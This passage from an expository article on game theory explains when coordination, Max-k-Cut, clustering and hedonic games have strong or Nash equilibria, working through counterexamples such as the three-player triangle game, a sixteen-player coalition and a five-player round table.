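| x, x, z | 3, 2, 1 | 4 | v₁ and v₂ switch to y: from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2 |
| x, y, y | 1, 3, 2 | 4 | v₂ and v₀ switch to z: from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2 |
| z, y, z | 2, 1, 3 | 4 | v₀ and v₁ switch to x: from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2 |
| x, y, z | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | v₀ switches to z: from 1 to 2 |
| x, x, y | 3, 2, 0 | 3 | v₂ switches to z: from 0 to 1 |
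| z, y, y | 0, 3, 2 | 3 | v₀ switches to x: from 0 to 1 |
| z, x, z | 2, 0, 3 | 3 | v₁ switches to y: from 0 to 1 |
| z, x, y | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | v₀ switches to x: from 0 to 3 |

The states in the top three rows are Nash equilibria, but in each of them a pair can gain by deviating together. The first two of these moves each lead to the next row, and the third leads back to the top, forming a cycle. In each move, the two deviators gain 1 each and create a link of weight 2 between themselves, so by the double-counting identity Φ stays at 4, its maximum in this game.

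Even with the three extra players, the graph has only one cycle, and for each colour, the players who can choose it form a path. With equal weights, either fact would guarantee a strong equilibrium. Apt and colleagues therefore note that their theorems on pseudoforests, colour forests and 2-equilibria do not carry over to weighted links.

To see when the triangle is unstable, let w be the weight of each link and b the size of each bonus. In the top row, v₁ goes from w to w + b and v₂ goes from b to w. Both gain exactly when 0 < b < w. The same holds in the next two rows, and for such b the single moves in the other rows are profitable too. Outside this range, the game has a strong equilibrium:

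- If b = 0, the top row is one. Players v₀ and v₁ already get the most they can, and v₂ cannot match anybody unless one of them moves.
- If b ≥ w, it is a strong equilibrium for all three to choose their bonus colours, since a player's other colour pays at most w.

So the game has no 2-equilibrium exactly when the bonus is positive but smaller than the weight of a link. Equal weights cannot produce such a bonus, because if every link has weight w, including those to the extra players, one extra player gives a bonus of w and several give a multiple of w.

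### Bonuses make circular preferences possible

The three players' preferences form a cycle. Player v₀ gets 3 from matching v₁ at x and 2 from matching v₂ at z. Similarly, v₁ prefers v₂ to v₀, and v₂ prefers v₀ to v₁.

Symmetric link weights alone cannot create such a circle. For v₀ to prefer v₁, the link v₀v₁ must be heavier than v₀v₂. For v₁ to prefer v₂, v₁v₂ must be heavier than v₀v₁, and for v₂ to prefer v₀, v₀v₂ must be heavier than v₁v₂. The link v₀v₁ would then have to be heavier than itself. Without bonuses, the triangle therefore has a strong equilibrium for any link weights, in which the two players on the heaviest link match and neither can do better. A bonus can create the circle because it goes to only one of the two players who match.

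If the link weights differ, one bonus is enough to rule out a 2-equilibrium. Let v₀v₁ have weight 2, v₁v₂ weight 3 and v₀v₂ weight 4, and let only v₀ have a bonus, of 3 for x. Player v₀ then gets 5 with v₁ and 4 with v₂, so the preferences form the same cycle as before. The same three pair moves are profitable, and in each of the other five states a single player can gain by moving alone, so the game has no 2-equilibrium. It has only four players, counting the extra player who stands for the bonus.

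The gains can be large relative to the players' current payoffs. In the game with w = 2 and b = 1, one member of each pair doubles their payoff and the other's rises by half. In general, the payoffs grow by the factors w/b and (w + b)/w. Rahn and Schäfer choose the weights that make the smaller factor as large as possible, which happens when the two factors are equal. With b = 1, this means w = 1 + 1/w, so w is the golden ratio, about 1.618. One deviator's payoff then rises from 1 to 1.618 and the other's from 1.618 to 2.618. In every state, some player or pair can raise their payoffs by at least this factor, so the game has no strong equilibrium even if we ignore deviations that yield smaller improvements.

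### Trees are safe whatever the weights

On a graph without cycles, a profitable deviation can lower Φ when weights differ, as happened on the path with weights 0.9, 1 and 0.9. The graph still has a strong equilibrium, which Rahn and Schäfer find by backward induction, the method sketched earlier for hypergraphs.

The players choose in turn, starting from a root. Every player except the root sees the choice of their inner neighbour, the next player on the way to the root. All players foresee how their outer neighbours would reply.

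Let E(u, c) be player u's payoff from choosing colour c, counting u's bonus and the outer neighbours who would reply with c, but not the inner neighbour. If the inner neighbour has colour x, u adds the weight of the inner link to E(u, x) and then picks the colour with the highest value. If x is tied for the highest value, u picks x. The root picks the colour with the highest E.

Suppose a coalition could profitably deviate from the resulting colouring. Then a connected group of players who all move to one colour x could also profitably deviate, because deviators elsewhere or with other colours add nothing to their payoffs. Let v be the member of this group nearest the root, so v's inner neighbour does not move.

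1. Consider the players further out than v who have colour x after the deviation. Each of them would also have replied with x if their inner neighbour had chosen x. Steps 2 and 3 prove this, starting with the outermost players.
2. If such a player u did not deviate, u had already chosen x. An inner neighbour with colour x can only make x more attractive.
3. If u did deviate, suppose that u would have replied to x with another colour y. Then E(u, y) is at least E(u, x) plus the weight of the inner link. After the deviation, u gets at most that sum, since E(u, x) already counts every outer neighbour who now has x. But u had at least E(u, y) before, because choosing y was possible. So u has not gained, which is a contradiction.
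4. It follows that E(v, x) already counts every outer neighbour who has x after the deviation. Since v's inner neighbour has not moved, v gets no more than it could have had by choosing x in the first place. So v does not gain either, and no profitable deviation exists.

Foresight here lets players coordinate without an agreement. Suppose the root can choose a, with a bonus of 1, or b. Two outer neighbours can each choose b or a private colour with a bonus of 1, and both links have weight 2. If everyone takes their bonus, nobody gains by moving alone, though the root and either neighbour would gain by moving to b together. When the players choose in turn, the root knows that both neighbours would follow it to b, so it chooses b and gets 4.

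A strong equilibrium still exists on a tree when players have individual preferences, because each preference can be modelled as a link to an extra player with only one colour, and such a link never closes a cycle. The proof requires that links reward only matching colours. Rahn and Schäfer give an example without a strong equilibrium in which two players, u and v, can each cooperate or be selfish. Each gets a bonus of 3 for being selfish. Their link pays each of them 4 if both cooperate, 2 if only v cooperates, and nothing if v is selfish.

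| | v cooperates | v is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| u cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| u is selfish | 5, 2 | 3, 3 |

If u chooses first, u cooperates, since v then cooperates too. But both cooperating is not a Nash equilibrium when they choose at the same time, because u could switch to being selfish and get 5. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to be selfish, and both would prefer that they both cooperate, so there is no strong equilibrium even though the graph is a single link.

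### When everyone can choose every colour

In the triangle, the three players could not all choose the same colour because their lists were limited. *Approximate Equilibrium and Incentivizing Social Coordination* (Anshelevich and Sekar, 2014) studies games in which every player can choose any colour but players value the colours differently. For instance, a company might refuse to adopt a common standard because it values its own technology more than compatibility.

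If players cared only about matching their neighbours, they could all choose the same colour and nobody could do better. If they also have individual preferences for particular colours, a strong equilibrium may not exist once there are three colours, even if both players on each link gain the same amount from matching. In a five-player example by Anshelevich and Sekar, every Nash equilibrium has two players with different colours who can both gain by moving together to the third colour.

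Three players are in fact enough, because strong preferences can replace limited lists. Keep the triangle with links of weight 2 and let the players value the colours as follows:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| v₁ | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 5 | 6 |

A player who chooses a colour worth 0 gets at most 4, from two companions, and can get at least 5 by switching. Only the eight states of the original game could therefore be 2-equilibria, and none is, because adding 5 to every payoff does not change which deviations are profitable. Adding more colours that nobody values would not create a 2-equilibrium, since a player choosing one of them would also get at most 4. The earlier example in which three players share options with different costs works in much the same way.

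Anshelevich and Sekar show that a strong equilibrium always exists with two colours, even if the two players on a link gain different amounts from it. To reach one, everybody starts at colour 1, and groups that can profitably move to colour 2 do so until no such group is left.

Nobody will want to go back. Suppose a group could gain by returning to colour 1, and consider one of its members who left first. Just before this member left, colour 1 had all the players who are there now and the whole returning group, so returning gives the member at most what they had then. But they gained by leaving, and players have only joined colour 2 since, so returning would make them worse off. If other players moved from 1 to 2 at the same time, the returning group would have fewer players with them at colour 1, so this cannot help either.

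Unlike the earlier proof with Φ, this one does not need symmetric weights. The weights must still be non-negative, because the proof assumes that a player is never worse off when more players join them.

### One-way links can rule out Nash equilibria

Many links benefit one side more than the other, or only one side. *Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) gives the example of countries that each choose a trade treaty. Trade between countries that choose the same treaty is tax-free, and each country wants to maximise the tax-free share of its imports. One country may supply half of another's imports but buy almost nothing from it.

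With one-way links, the triangle does not even have a Nash equilibrium. Keep the lists and the bonuses of 1, but let each link pay only one player:

- v₁ gets 2 for matching v₀ at x.
- v₂ gets 2 for matching v₁ at y.
- v₀ gets 2 for matching v₂ at z.

We say a player is at home when they choose their own bonus colour. Player v₁ can match v₀ only at x, which is v₀'s bonus colour. So v₁ wants to leave home when v₀ is at home, and to stay at home otherwise. Likewise, v₂ wants to do the opposite of v₁, and v₀ the opposite of v₂. Three players in a circle cannot all do the opposite of the one before, so in every state at least one player wants to change colour. Apart from the names, this game appears in Apt and colleagues' later paper on weighted graphs.

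Equal weights do not prevent this. In the 2016 paper, Apt and colleagues build a nine-player version in which every link has weight 1 and there are no bonuses. Three of the extra players have only one colour each and replace the bonuses. The other three are copiers. One of them gains only from matching v₀, so it always copies v₀'s colour. Player v₁ gains 1 from matching v₀ and 1 from matching the copier, which together replace a link of weight 2. If the links ran both ways, the copier would also gain from matching v₁ and might not follow v₀.

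Such a game cannot have a potential like Φ. When v₀ leaves x, v₁ may lose 2, but v₀'s payoff does not include this loss. With symmetric links, the player who leaves loses as much as the one left behind.

Anshelevich and Sekar identify a condition under which a Nash equilibrium exists even when linked players benefit unequally. The condition is that each player i has a positive number γᵢ, and any two linked players i and j split the total benefit w of their link in the ratio γᵢ to γⱼ. Player i then gets γᵢw/(γᵢ + γⱼ). Dividing each player's payoffs, including bonuses, by that player's γ makes the link worth w/(γᵢ + γⱼ) to both players.

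Measuring a player's payoffs in a different unit does not change which deviations are profitable, so a game that meets the condition has the same Nash and strong equilibria as a game with symmetric weights. For instance, three players with the numbers 1, 2 and 4 can split the payoffs from their links 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 1 to 4. But if each player in a triangle gets twice as much from their link to the next player as that player does, no such numbers exist, because each player's number would have to be twice the next player's around the whole triangle.

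### Which one-way graphs are safe

The simplest case in which a strong equilibrium always exists is a directed acyclic graph, where following the links never leads back to the start. The players can then be ordered so that each gains only from earlier players. In any profitable deviation, the earliest deviator gains and everyone before them keeps the same payoff, so the first payoff to change in this order increases. Every improvement path therefore ends in a strong equilibrium, whatever the weights and bonuses. The players can also reach one by choosing their best colours one after another in this order.

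If a coordination game is played on a one-way graph with no cycles, every Nash equilibrium is also strong. Apt and colleagues prove that on any one-way graph, a coalition that profitably deviates from a Nash equilibrium must contain a one-way cycle of players who all move to the same colour. Otherwise, some deviator would gain nothing from others moving to the same colour and could have gained by moving alone, which a Nash equilibrium rules out.

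The theorem on colour forests does not extend to games with one-way links, which can lack a Nash equilibrium even when each colour on its own is free of cycles. In the one-way triangle, only two players can choose any given colour, so no one-way cycle can have a single colour, but there is still no Nash equilibrium.

Several other cases are safe:

- **Complete graphs with equal weights.** Every player gains from every other, so the links run both ways and the earlier argument with sorted payoffs applies. Adding bonuses can destroy this guarantee, since the original triangle is a complete graph with three bonuses.
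- **Two colours.** The argument about players leaving colour 1 does not require links to benefit both sides. Apt and colleagues show that from any starting point, at most 2n moves by suitable coalitions lead to a strong equilibrium, where n is the number of players.
- **Trees.** The proof by backward induction compares only different payoffs of the same player, so it still works if links on a tree pay the two sides different amounts, or pay one side nothing.

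With two colours and one-way links, some improvement paths never end. Suppose the players stand in a ring and each gains only from matching the one before. If one player has colour a and all the others b, the next player can switch to a, and the first player can then switch to b to match the one before it. This moves the single a one place along the ring, and the same two switches can repeat forever.

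A ring always has a strong equilibrium if all its links have weight 1 and the bonuses are whole numbers. A player then never needs to choose a colour with less than their highest bonus, because matching adds only 1 to their payoff and taking a smaller bonus lowers it by at least 1. In the one-way triangle, by contrast, a link of weight 2 outweighs a bonus of 1.

With other link weights, a guarantee remains if only a few players have bonuses or only a few links have unusual weights. Apt and colleagues give these bounds for a ring of n players with whole-number bonuses:

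| Link weights | Players with bonuses | Moves needed to reach a strong equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| any | at most one | at most 2n |
| at most one differs from 1 | any number | at most 3n |
| any | two | at most 3n + 1 |
| two differ from 1 | any number | at most 4n |

These limits cannot be raised to three, because the one-way triangle has three players with bonuses and three links of weight 2. Simon and Wojtczak likewise argue in *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs* that natural extensions of the safe classes include games without a Nash equilibrium.

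In the proof for two players with bonuses, the players take turns round the ring, each choosing their best colour. Players without bonuses can gain only by copying the player before them, so only the two with bonuses introduce new colours. If these two introduced new colours three times in a row, the third would come from the same player as the first. That player would only get the same bonus again, and so would not gain by switching. One of the two must therefore eventually copy a colour instead, and the process soon stops.

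This procedure leads to a Nash equilibrium, from which at most one joint move by all the players leads to a strong equilibrium. Any coalition that leaves somebody out has a member whose predecessor in the ring does not move. This member could gain just as much by moving alone, which is impossible in a Nash equilibrium. So in a ring of 100 players, every Nash equilibrium is stable against coalitions of up to 99. Only a move by all 100 to the same colour can break it, and if they choose that colour well, the result is a strong equilibrium.

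If every link in a graph has weight 1 and the only one-way cycles are rings that share no players, one can settle the rings one at a time, starting with those that do not depend on any others. Players who have already settled provide fixed bonuses to players in later rings. Apt and colleagues also find strong equilibria in chains of rings, where each ring shares one player with the next. The neighbouring rings give bonuses to the one or two shared players in a ring, so the result for two players with bonuses applies. Settling one ring can unsettle the previous one, but they prove that a suitable sequence of moves still ends.

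The one-way triangle can also keep players from reaching a strong equilibrium in a game that has one. In an example from Apt and colleagues, twelve players can all choose the same three colours, and three of them form a one-way triangle. If everybody chooses the same colour, the outcome is a strong equilibrium. But from one starting point, the nine other players cannot gain by deviating, and their colours act as fixed bonuses for the three in the triangle. Those three then change colours forever, and no coalition ever has a profitable move that would break the cycle.

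## Games in which players want to differ: the maximum cut game

The maximum cut game, or Max-k-Cut game, models situations in which players want to differ from their neighbours, such as nearby radio stations choosing frequencies or companies in the same region choosing which product to sell. All players choose from the same k colours. Each link has a nonnegative weight, and each player earns the total weight of the links to neighbours with a different colour. The links between players with different colours form the cut. Both players on such a link receive its weight, so social welfare is twice the weight of the cut. A colouring is optimal if no other colouring has a heavier cut.

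A player's payoff also equals the total weight of their links, which never changes, minus the weight of their links to neighbours with the same colour. *Coalition Resilient Outcomes in Max k-Cut Games* (Carosi, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2018) points out that this makes the game a hedonic game with at most k groups. Its weights are symmetric and none is positive. When there are fewer colours than players, some players have to share a colour.

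A player who gains by changing colour alone increases the cut by the same amount, so every optimal colouring is a Nash equilibrium. With two colours, every such colouring is also a strong equilibrium, by the two-colour theorem, but the three-colour case is harder.

### Why small coalitions cannot leave an optimal colouring

Call a link a conflict if its ends have the same colour. The double-counting identity for coordination games then takes this form:

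**change in the cut = sum of the members' gains − net weight of the conflicts removed inside the coalition.**

A coalition that profitably leaves an optimal colouring cannot raise the cut, so it must remove a lot of conflict among its own members. Small coalitions cannot do this, for the following reasons:

1. Every deviator moves to a colour that some other deviator leaves. Otherwise the deviator would do at least as well by moving alone, which is impossible because the colouring is a Nash equilibrium.
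2. The deviators therefore start with at least two colours. If they start with exactly two, they all switch to the other one, and the cut rises as in the two-colour theorem.
3. So the deviators must start with at least three colours. If there are only three deviators, they all have different colours and no conflicts to remove.

This shows that every optimal colouring is a 3-equilibrium, whatever the weights, a result that Laurent Gourvès and Jérôme Monnot published in 2009.

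If every link has weight 1, each deviator gains at least 1, so a coalition must remove at least as many conflicts as it has members. No coalition of up to seven can do so. Seven players remove the most conflicts when five start at one colour and one at each of two others, and the five then split three and two between those two colours. This removes at most 3 × 2 = 6 conflicts. With eight players, six could split three and three and remove nine conflicts, so this argument does not rule out coalitions of eight. Carosi and colleagues proved that optimal colourings withstand coalitions of five, and *Optimal Colorings of Max k-Cut Game* (Garuglieri, Madeo and colleagues, 2020) extended this to seven.

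### With unequal weights, four players can be enough

Gourvès and Monnot also showed that with weighted links and three or more colours, four players can sometimes profitably deviate together from an optimal colouring. A small example has three colours and seven players. Three of the players are anchors, linked to one another with weight 100, and the other four are u, v, w and x. The anchors have different colours in any optimal colouring, so we can number the colours after them. The link between u and v has weight 5, and u and v each have links of weight 3 to both w and x. The table shows the four players' links to the anchors and what happens when all four deviate.

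| Player | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Move | Weight of conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 4 | 100 | 1 to 2 | 5 → 4 |
| v | 0 | 100 | 4 | 1 to 3 | 5 → 4 |
| w | 0 | 1 | 100 | 2 to 1 | 1 → 0 |
| x | 0 | 100 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 1 → 0 |

Before the deviation, the conflicts have a total weight of 7. Every other colouring has conflicts of total weight at least 8, except those that only rename the colours. The four deviators gain 1 each and remove a conflict of weight 5 between u and v, so the cut falls by 1. They have to move together because u gains only if w leaves colour 2, v gains only if x leaves colour 3, and w and x gain only if both u and v leave colour 1.

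The outcome they reach is a strong equilibrium. Players w and x have no conflicts left, u and v would each have conflicts of weight 6 if they returned to colour 1, and no anchor can gain. None of the game's optimal colourings is a strong equilibrium.

Carosi and colleagues showed that no potential, whether the cut or any other, can prove existence for all weighted games, even if a coalition may deviate only when no smaller part of it could gain. In their example, four players move together, and then four moves by single players restore the original colouring.

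### The conjecture for equal weights

Carosi and colleagues conjectured that when all links have weight 1, every optimal colouring is a strong equilibrium, and Garuglieri and colleagues made the same conjecture. Apart from the results for coalitions of up to five and seven, several special cases supported it:

- **Few neighbours.** Suppose that nobody has more than 2k − 1 neighbours. Some colour then appears at most once among a player's neighbours, so in a Nash equilibrium each player has at most one conflict. A coalition has at most half as many internal conflicts as members, which is too few. With three colours, this covers every graph in which players have at most five neighbours.
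- **Coalitions whose members are all linked.** In such a coalition, each colour must gain exactly as many deviators as it loses. We can then pick out a ring of deviators with different colours, each of whom takes the colour of the next, and who would gain without the others' help. They start with no conflicts among themselves, so the cut rises.
- **No short cycles.** If the shortest cycle has g players, an optimal colouring withstands coalitions of up to 2g − 3. This improves on seven once g is at least 6.

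Gourvès and Monnot had also proved that optimal colourings are strong equilibria if there are at most two more players than colours, and this holds even with unequal weights.

### A coalition of sixteen

*Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (Gogoi, 2026) disproved the conjecture for every k ≥ 3, using a graph developed in dialogue with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The graph has 16 + 25k players, or 91 with three colours. Sixteen players form the core, and the other 25k are anchors.

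The core consists of four groups, A, B, C and D, with four players each and no links within a group. The links between the groups are as follows:

- Every member of A has a link to every member of D.
- Player bᵢ has links to all members of A and D except aᵢ and dᵢ.
- Player cᵢ has links to aᵢ, bᵢ and one other member of B. The extra links join c₁ to b₂, c₂ to b₁, c₃ to b₄ and c₄ to b₃.

Each colour has a set of 25 anchors, which all start with that colour. Each anchor is linked to every anchor in the other sets and to none in its own. Since all links have weight 1, the number of links from a core player to a set replaces the weights used in the seven-player game.

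| Group | Links to anchor set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Each further set | Move | Conflicts per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 to 3 | 4 → 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 to 1 | 1 → 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 to 2 | 1 → 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 to 2 | 4 → 3 |

Before the deviation, all members of A and D have colour 1, so the 16 links between them are conflicts. To gain by separating, A needs C to leave colour 3, and D needs B to leave colour 2. C also needs B to leave colour 2, and B needs both A and D to leave colour 1. If all sixteen players move, each gains 1.

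The coalition gains 16 in total and removes 16 internal conflicts, but it creates 16 new conflicts with the anchors. Those in set 2 had 4 conflicts with B and now have 12 with D, and those in set 3 had 4 with C and now have 12 with A. The graph has 24 conflicts both before and after the move, so the cut stays the same.

### Why 24 conflicts is the minimum

To complete the counterexample, Gogoi has to show that the starting colouring is optimal. Suppose that some colouring had fewer than 24 conflicts.

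First, each anchor set would still have a colour of its own. A conflict between two anchors involves at most one member of any set, so with fewer than 25 conflicts, every set has a member who is in conflict with no other anchor. If we choose one such member from each set, the chosen members are all linked to one another, so they have k different colours. Any other anchor is linked to the chosen members of every set but its own, and cannot share their colours because they have no conflicts with other anchors. It must therefore have the same colour as the chosen member of its own set, and we can number the colours as before.

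Second, we can assume that each core player uses one of its two colours in the table, either the one before the move or the one after it. Any other colour gives the player at least six conflicts with anchors. A member of A has eight neighbours in the core, three anchor neighbours with colour 3 and none with colour 1. Its conflicts under colour 1 and its conflicts under colour 3 therefore add up to at most 11, so one of these colours causes at most five. The same calculation gives at most four for B, two for C and five for D. A player using any other colour therefore always has fewer conflicts after switching to the better of its two table colours.

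Let x be the number of players in A with colour 1, y the number in B with colour 1, and z the number of positions i where both aᵢ and bᵢ have colour 1.

1. Players in A and B can share only colour 1, which causes xy − z conflicts. Their conflicts with anchors add 3(4 − x) + (4 − y).
2. If everyone in C chose colour 2, they would have 2(4 − y) conflicts with B. Player cᵢ can save at most one conflict by choosing colour 3 instead, and only if aᵢ has colour 1 and bᵢ has colour 2. This is true for x − z positions, so C has at least 2(4 − y) − (x − z) conflicts.
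3. Player dᵢ has x + y conflicts at colour 1 and 6 − y at colour 2 if bᵢ has colour 2. If bᵢ has colour 1, the numbers are x + y − 1 and 7 − y. At best, each member of D chooses the smaller number.

When we add these up, z cancels out, and the number of conflicts is at least

24 − 4x − 3y + xy + y · min(x + y − 1, 7 − y) + (4 − y) · min(x + y, 6 − y).

Only 25 combinations of x and y are possible:

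| | y = 0 | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| x = 1 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 26 | 24 |
| x = 2 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 24 |
| x = 3 | 24 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 24 |
| x = 4 | 24 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 24 |

No entry is below 24, so the starting colouring (x = 4, y = 0) and the colouring after the move (x = 0, y = 4) are both optimal. The smallest coalition that can profitably leave an optimal colouring has from 8 to 16 players, since coalitions of seven cannot do so. Gogoi does not claim that 16 is the minimum.

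### Does some strong equilibrium always exist?

Gourvès and Monnot conjectured that every Max-k-Cut game has a strong equilibrium. Gogoi's example does not refute this, because a game may have a strong equilibrium even if some of its optimal colourings are unstable. For games with equal weights, Gogoi lists as open questions whether a strong equilibrium always exists and whether some optimal colouring is always one.

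In Gogoi's own graph, the answer to both is yes, because the colouring that the sixteen players move to is a strong equilibrium. After the move, members of B and C have no conflicts, so they will not deviate again. Members of A and D have three conflicts each, but they would have three with B at colour 1 and six with anchors at any other new colour. The anchors cannot gain either. A few have four conflicts, but each would have at least 22 with other anchors after changing colour.

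The seven-player game shows that there may be no stable optimal colouring when the weights are unequal. It is also an open question whether games with unequal weights always have a strong equilibrium, optimal or not.

If a strong equilibrium exists, its welfare cannot be very low. In any Nash equilibrium with k colours, a player's conflicts make up at most 1/k of the weight of their links, since otherwise the player would do better by switching colour. The cut therefore contains at least (k − 1)/k of the total weight, which is half with two colours and two thirds with three. Feldman and Friedler, in *A Unified Framework for Strong Price of Anarchy in Clustering Games*, prove that strong equilibria achieve at least 2/3 of the best possible welfare with two colours and 8/11 with three. These higher guarantees hold only if very large coalitions can form. With two colours and n players, an outcome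 that withstands all coalitions of up to about n^0.9 players may still have little more than half of the best possible welfare.

### Networks with links of both kinds

People may want to agree with some of their neighbours and differ from others, for example when they form political opinions. Feldman and Friedler model this with clustering games, which have two kinds of links. Both players receive the weight of a coordination link if they choose the same colour, and the weight of an anti-coordination link if they choose different ones. Coordination games on graphs have only coordination links, and Max-k-Cut games have only anti-coordination links.

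An anti-coordination link of weight w affects players' choices in the same way as a link of weight −w in a coordination game, because the payoffs differ only by a constant. The earlier results for symmetric weights of either sign, including the two-colour theorem, therefore apply here too. Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks*, add individual preferences and links that give their two players different shares of the payoff.

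Some clustering games, such as the octahedron game, have no strong equilibrium because players have limited lists of colours. Feldman and Friedler asked whether one always exists when all players can choose from the same colours. It does if all links are coordination links, since everyone can choose the same colour. Gourvès and Monnot conjectured that it also does if all links are anti-coordination links. But a game with both kinds of link may have no strong equilibrium once there are three colours.

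The six-player game of Aziz and colleagues, published before Feldman and Friedler posed their question, is a counterexample. We can think of three of its players as hosts, X, Y and Z, and the other three as guests, v₀, v₁ and v₂. Guests have links of weight 4 to one another. The hosts have links of weight −33 to one another, and their links to the guests are:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 6 | −33 | 5 |
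| v₁ | 5 | 6 | −33 |
| v₂ | −33 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose everyone can choose any of three colours. If two hosts have the same colour, at least one of them gains by moving to a colour no host has. If the hosts all have different colours, a guest who shares a colour with a disliked host gains by changing colour. In the remaining cases, each guest shares a colour with one of the two hosts they like. The guests are then playing the triangle game from the previous section, with links of weight 4 and a bonus of 1 for the preferred host. The bonus is positive but smaller than the weight of a link, so some guest or pair of guests can always gain by changing colour.

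The game therefore has no 2-equilibrium, and adding colours does not create one. With a fourth colour, the three guests could meet without a host and get 8 each, but v₀ and v₁ could then join X together and get 10 and 9. Dislikes have the same effect in this game as limited lists, because each guest can join any host but there is one it will never stay with.

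## Hedonic games with negative weights

In a hedonic game, players can form as many groups as they like, so two players who dislike each other can always stay apart. But a player who likes them both may have to choose between them. Some games with such conflicts have no core partition, and so no strong equilibrium, even if all weights are symmetric.

### Five players at a round table

Woeginger gives an example with five players, numbered 0 to 4, who sit around a table with player i + 1 (mod 5) on the right of player i. Each player assigns weight 2 to the neighbour on their left, 1 to the neighbour on their right, and −4 to each of the other two.

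Every partition has a blocking coalition:

1. In any group of three or more, some member has a companion who is not a neighbour. That member gets at most 2 + 1 − 4 = −1 and would rather be alone. The same is true of a pair who are not neighbours.
2. This leaves partitions into pairs of neighbours and players on their own. Since five is odd, at least one player is alone. Call this player i.
3. The player on i's right is either alone too or in a pair with the next player along. In both cases the two of them block by forming a pair. Player i goes from 0 to 1, and the player on the right, who now has their left neighbour, goes from 0 or 1 to 2.

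Suppose player 0 is alone and the pairs are {1,2} and {3,4}. When player 1 leaves to join player 0, player 2 is alone, so player 3 leaves player 4 to join player 2. Continuing in this way leaves players 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3 alone in turn, and the fifth move restores the original partition. Each move requires only one player to deviate, so the game has no Nash stable partition either.

The result is different when the same values are used at a table with an even number of players, four or more. Everybody can now be paired with a neighbour, in two ways. Both pairings are core partitions, because if two neighbours from different pairs broke away together, one of them would leave their left neighbour and drop from 2 to 1. But one player in each pair is with their right neighbour, and if all these players switch to their left neighbours at once, each goes from 1 to 2. So neither pairing is a strong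 equilibrium, and no other partition is even Nash stable. With four players, the move is a swap like the one in Aziz and Brandl's four-player game.

### Symmetric weights guarantee a Nash stable partition

At the round table, players value their left neighbours more than those neighbours value them. If the weights were symmetric, a Nash stable partition would exist, by a theorem in Bogomolnaia and Jackson's *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (2002).

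Here Φ is the total weight of the links within groups. As in coordination games, when one player changes groups, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. So in a partition with the highest Φ, no single player can gain by changing groups.

*Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* shows that the same proof works if benefits come from larger teams as well as pairs. In these games, called subset-neutral, every set of players has a value as a team, which may be negative. A team is complete if all its members are in the same group, and each player gets the total value of the complete teams they belong to. The paper's example is a police department in which the chief can put officers on a case together only if they are in the same subdivision. When player i moves, only teams containing i break up or become complete, and i gets the full value of each.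 The total value of all complete teams therefore rises by i's gain.

Team values can represent preferences that weights on pairs cannot. Suppose there are three players, each pair is worth 1, and the trio is worth −10. A player gets 1 in a pair but 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 in the trio, so each player wants to be with either of the others but not with both at once.

Subset-neutral games also include every game in which payoffs depend only on group size, in the same way for all players. For instance, giving each pair a value of 1 and each trio a value of −3 produces payoffs of 0, 1 and −1 in groups of one, two and three. These games have a core partition as well as a Nash stable one. A core partition can be built by repeatedly forming, from the players who remain, a group of the size that gives the highest payoff. But some of these games have no strong equilibrium, including the earlier game with five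 players who like pairs best and being alone least, where no partition is both Nash stable and in the core.

### A coalition can block the best partition

This proof does not cover blocking coalitions, because a link between two members counts in both their payoffs but only once in Φ. The earlier path with weights 0.9, 1 and 0.9 also works as an example for hedonic games if every other pair of players has weight −10. Φ is highest when each middle player is with their outer neighbour, but the two middle players block that partition by pairing up.

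This game does have a core partition, in which the two middle players are together and the other two are alone. To rule out core partitions altogether, the blocking has to go round in a circle. The six-player game of Aziz and colleagues, which they adapted from one by Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), has these symmetric weights:

| Weight | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 1 |
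| 4 | 1 and 3, 3 and 5, 5 and 1 |
| −33 | all other pairs |

Players 1, 3 and 5 are the guests of the previous section, and players 2, 4 and 6 are the hosts. With free entry, the game has no 2-equilibrium. The core is also empty, so requiring the hosts' consent does not help:

1. No player's positive weights add up to more than 19. Anyone in a group with a player they dislike would therefore rather be alone.
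2. The only groups of three or more without a dislike are {1,3,5}, which gives each member 8, and the trios {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {5,6,1}. Each of these three trios gives its members 10, 11 and 9, in the order listed.
3. If none of the three trios has formed, everybody gets at most 8, and {1,2,3} blocks.
4. If {1,2,3} has formed, player 3 gets 9, and players 4 and 5 get at most 6. All of them gain by forming {3,4,5}. By symmetry, {5,6,1} blocks any partition that contains {3,4,5}, and {1,2,3} blocks any that contains {5,6,1}.

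Here is the resulting cycle:

| Partition | Blocking coalition | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, {5,6}, {4} | {3,4,5} | 3: from 9 to 10; 4: from 0 to 11; 5: from 6 to 9 |
| {3,4,5}, {1,2}, {6} | {5,6,1} | 5: from 9 to 10; 6: from 0 to 11; 1: from 6 to 9 |
| {5,6,1}, {3,4}, {2} | {1,2,3} | 1: from 9 to 10; 2: from 0 to 11; 3: from 6 to 9 |

The members of each blocking coalition gain 15 in total. The three links they create with one another also have a total weight of 15, so Φ stays the same by the double-counting identity. Φ is 21, its maximum, in all three partitions, so each partition is Nash stable even though a coalition blocks it.

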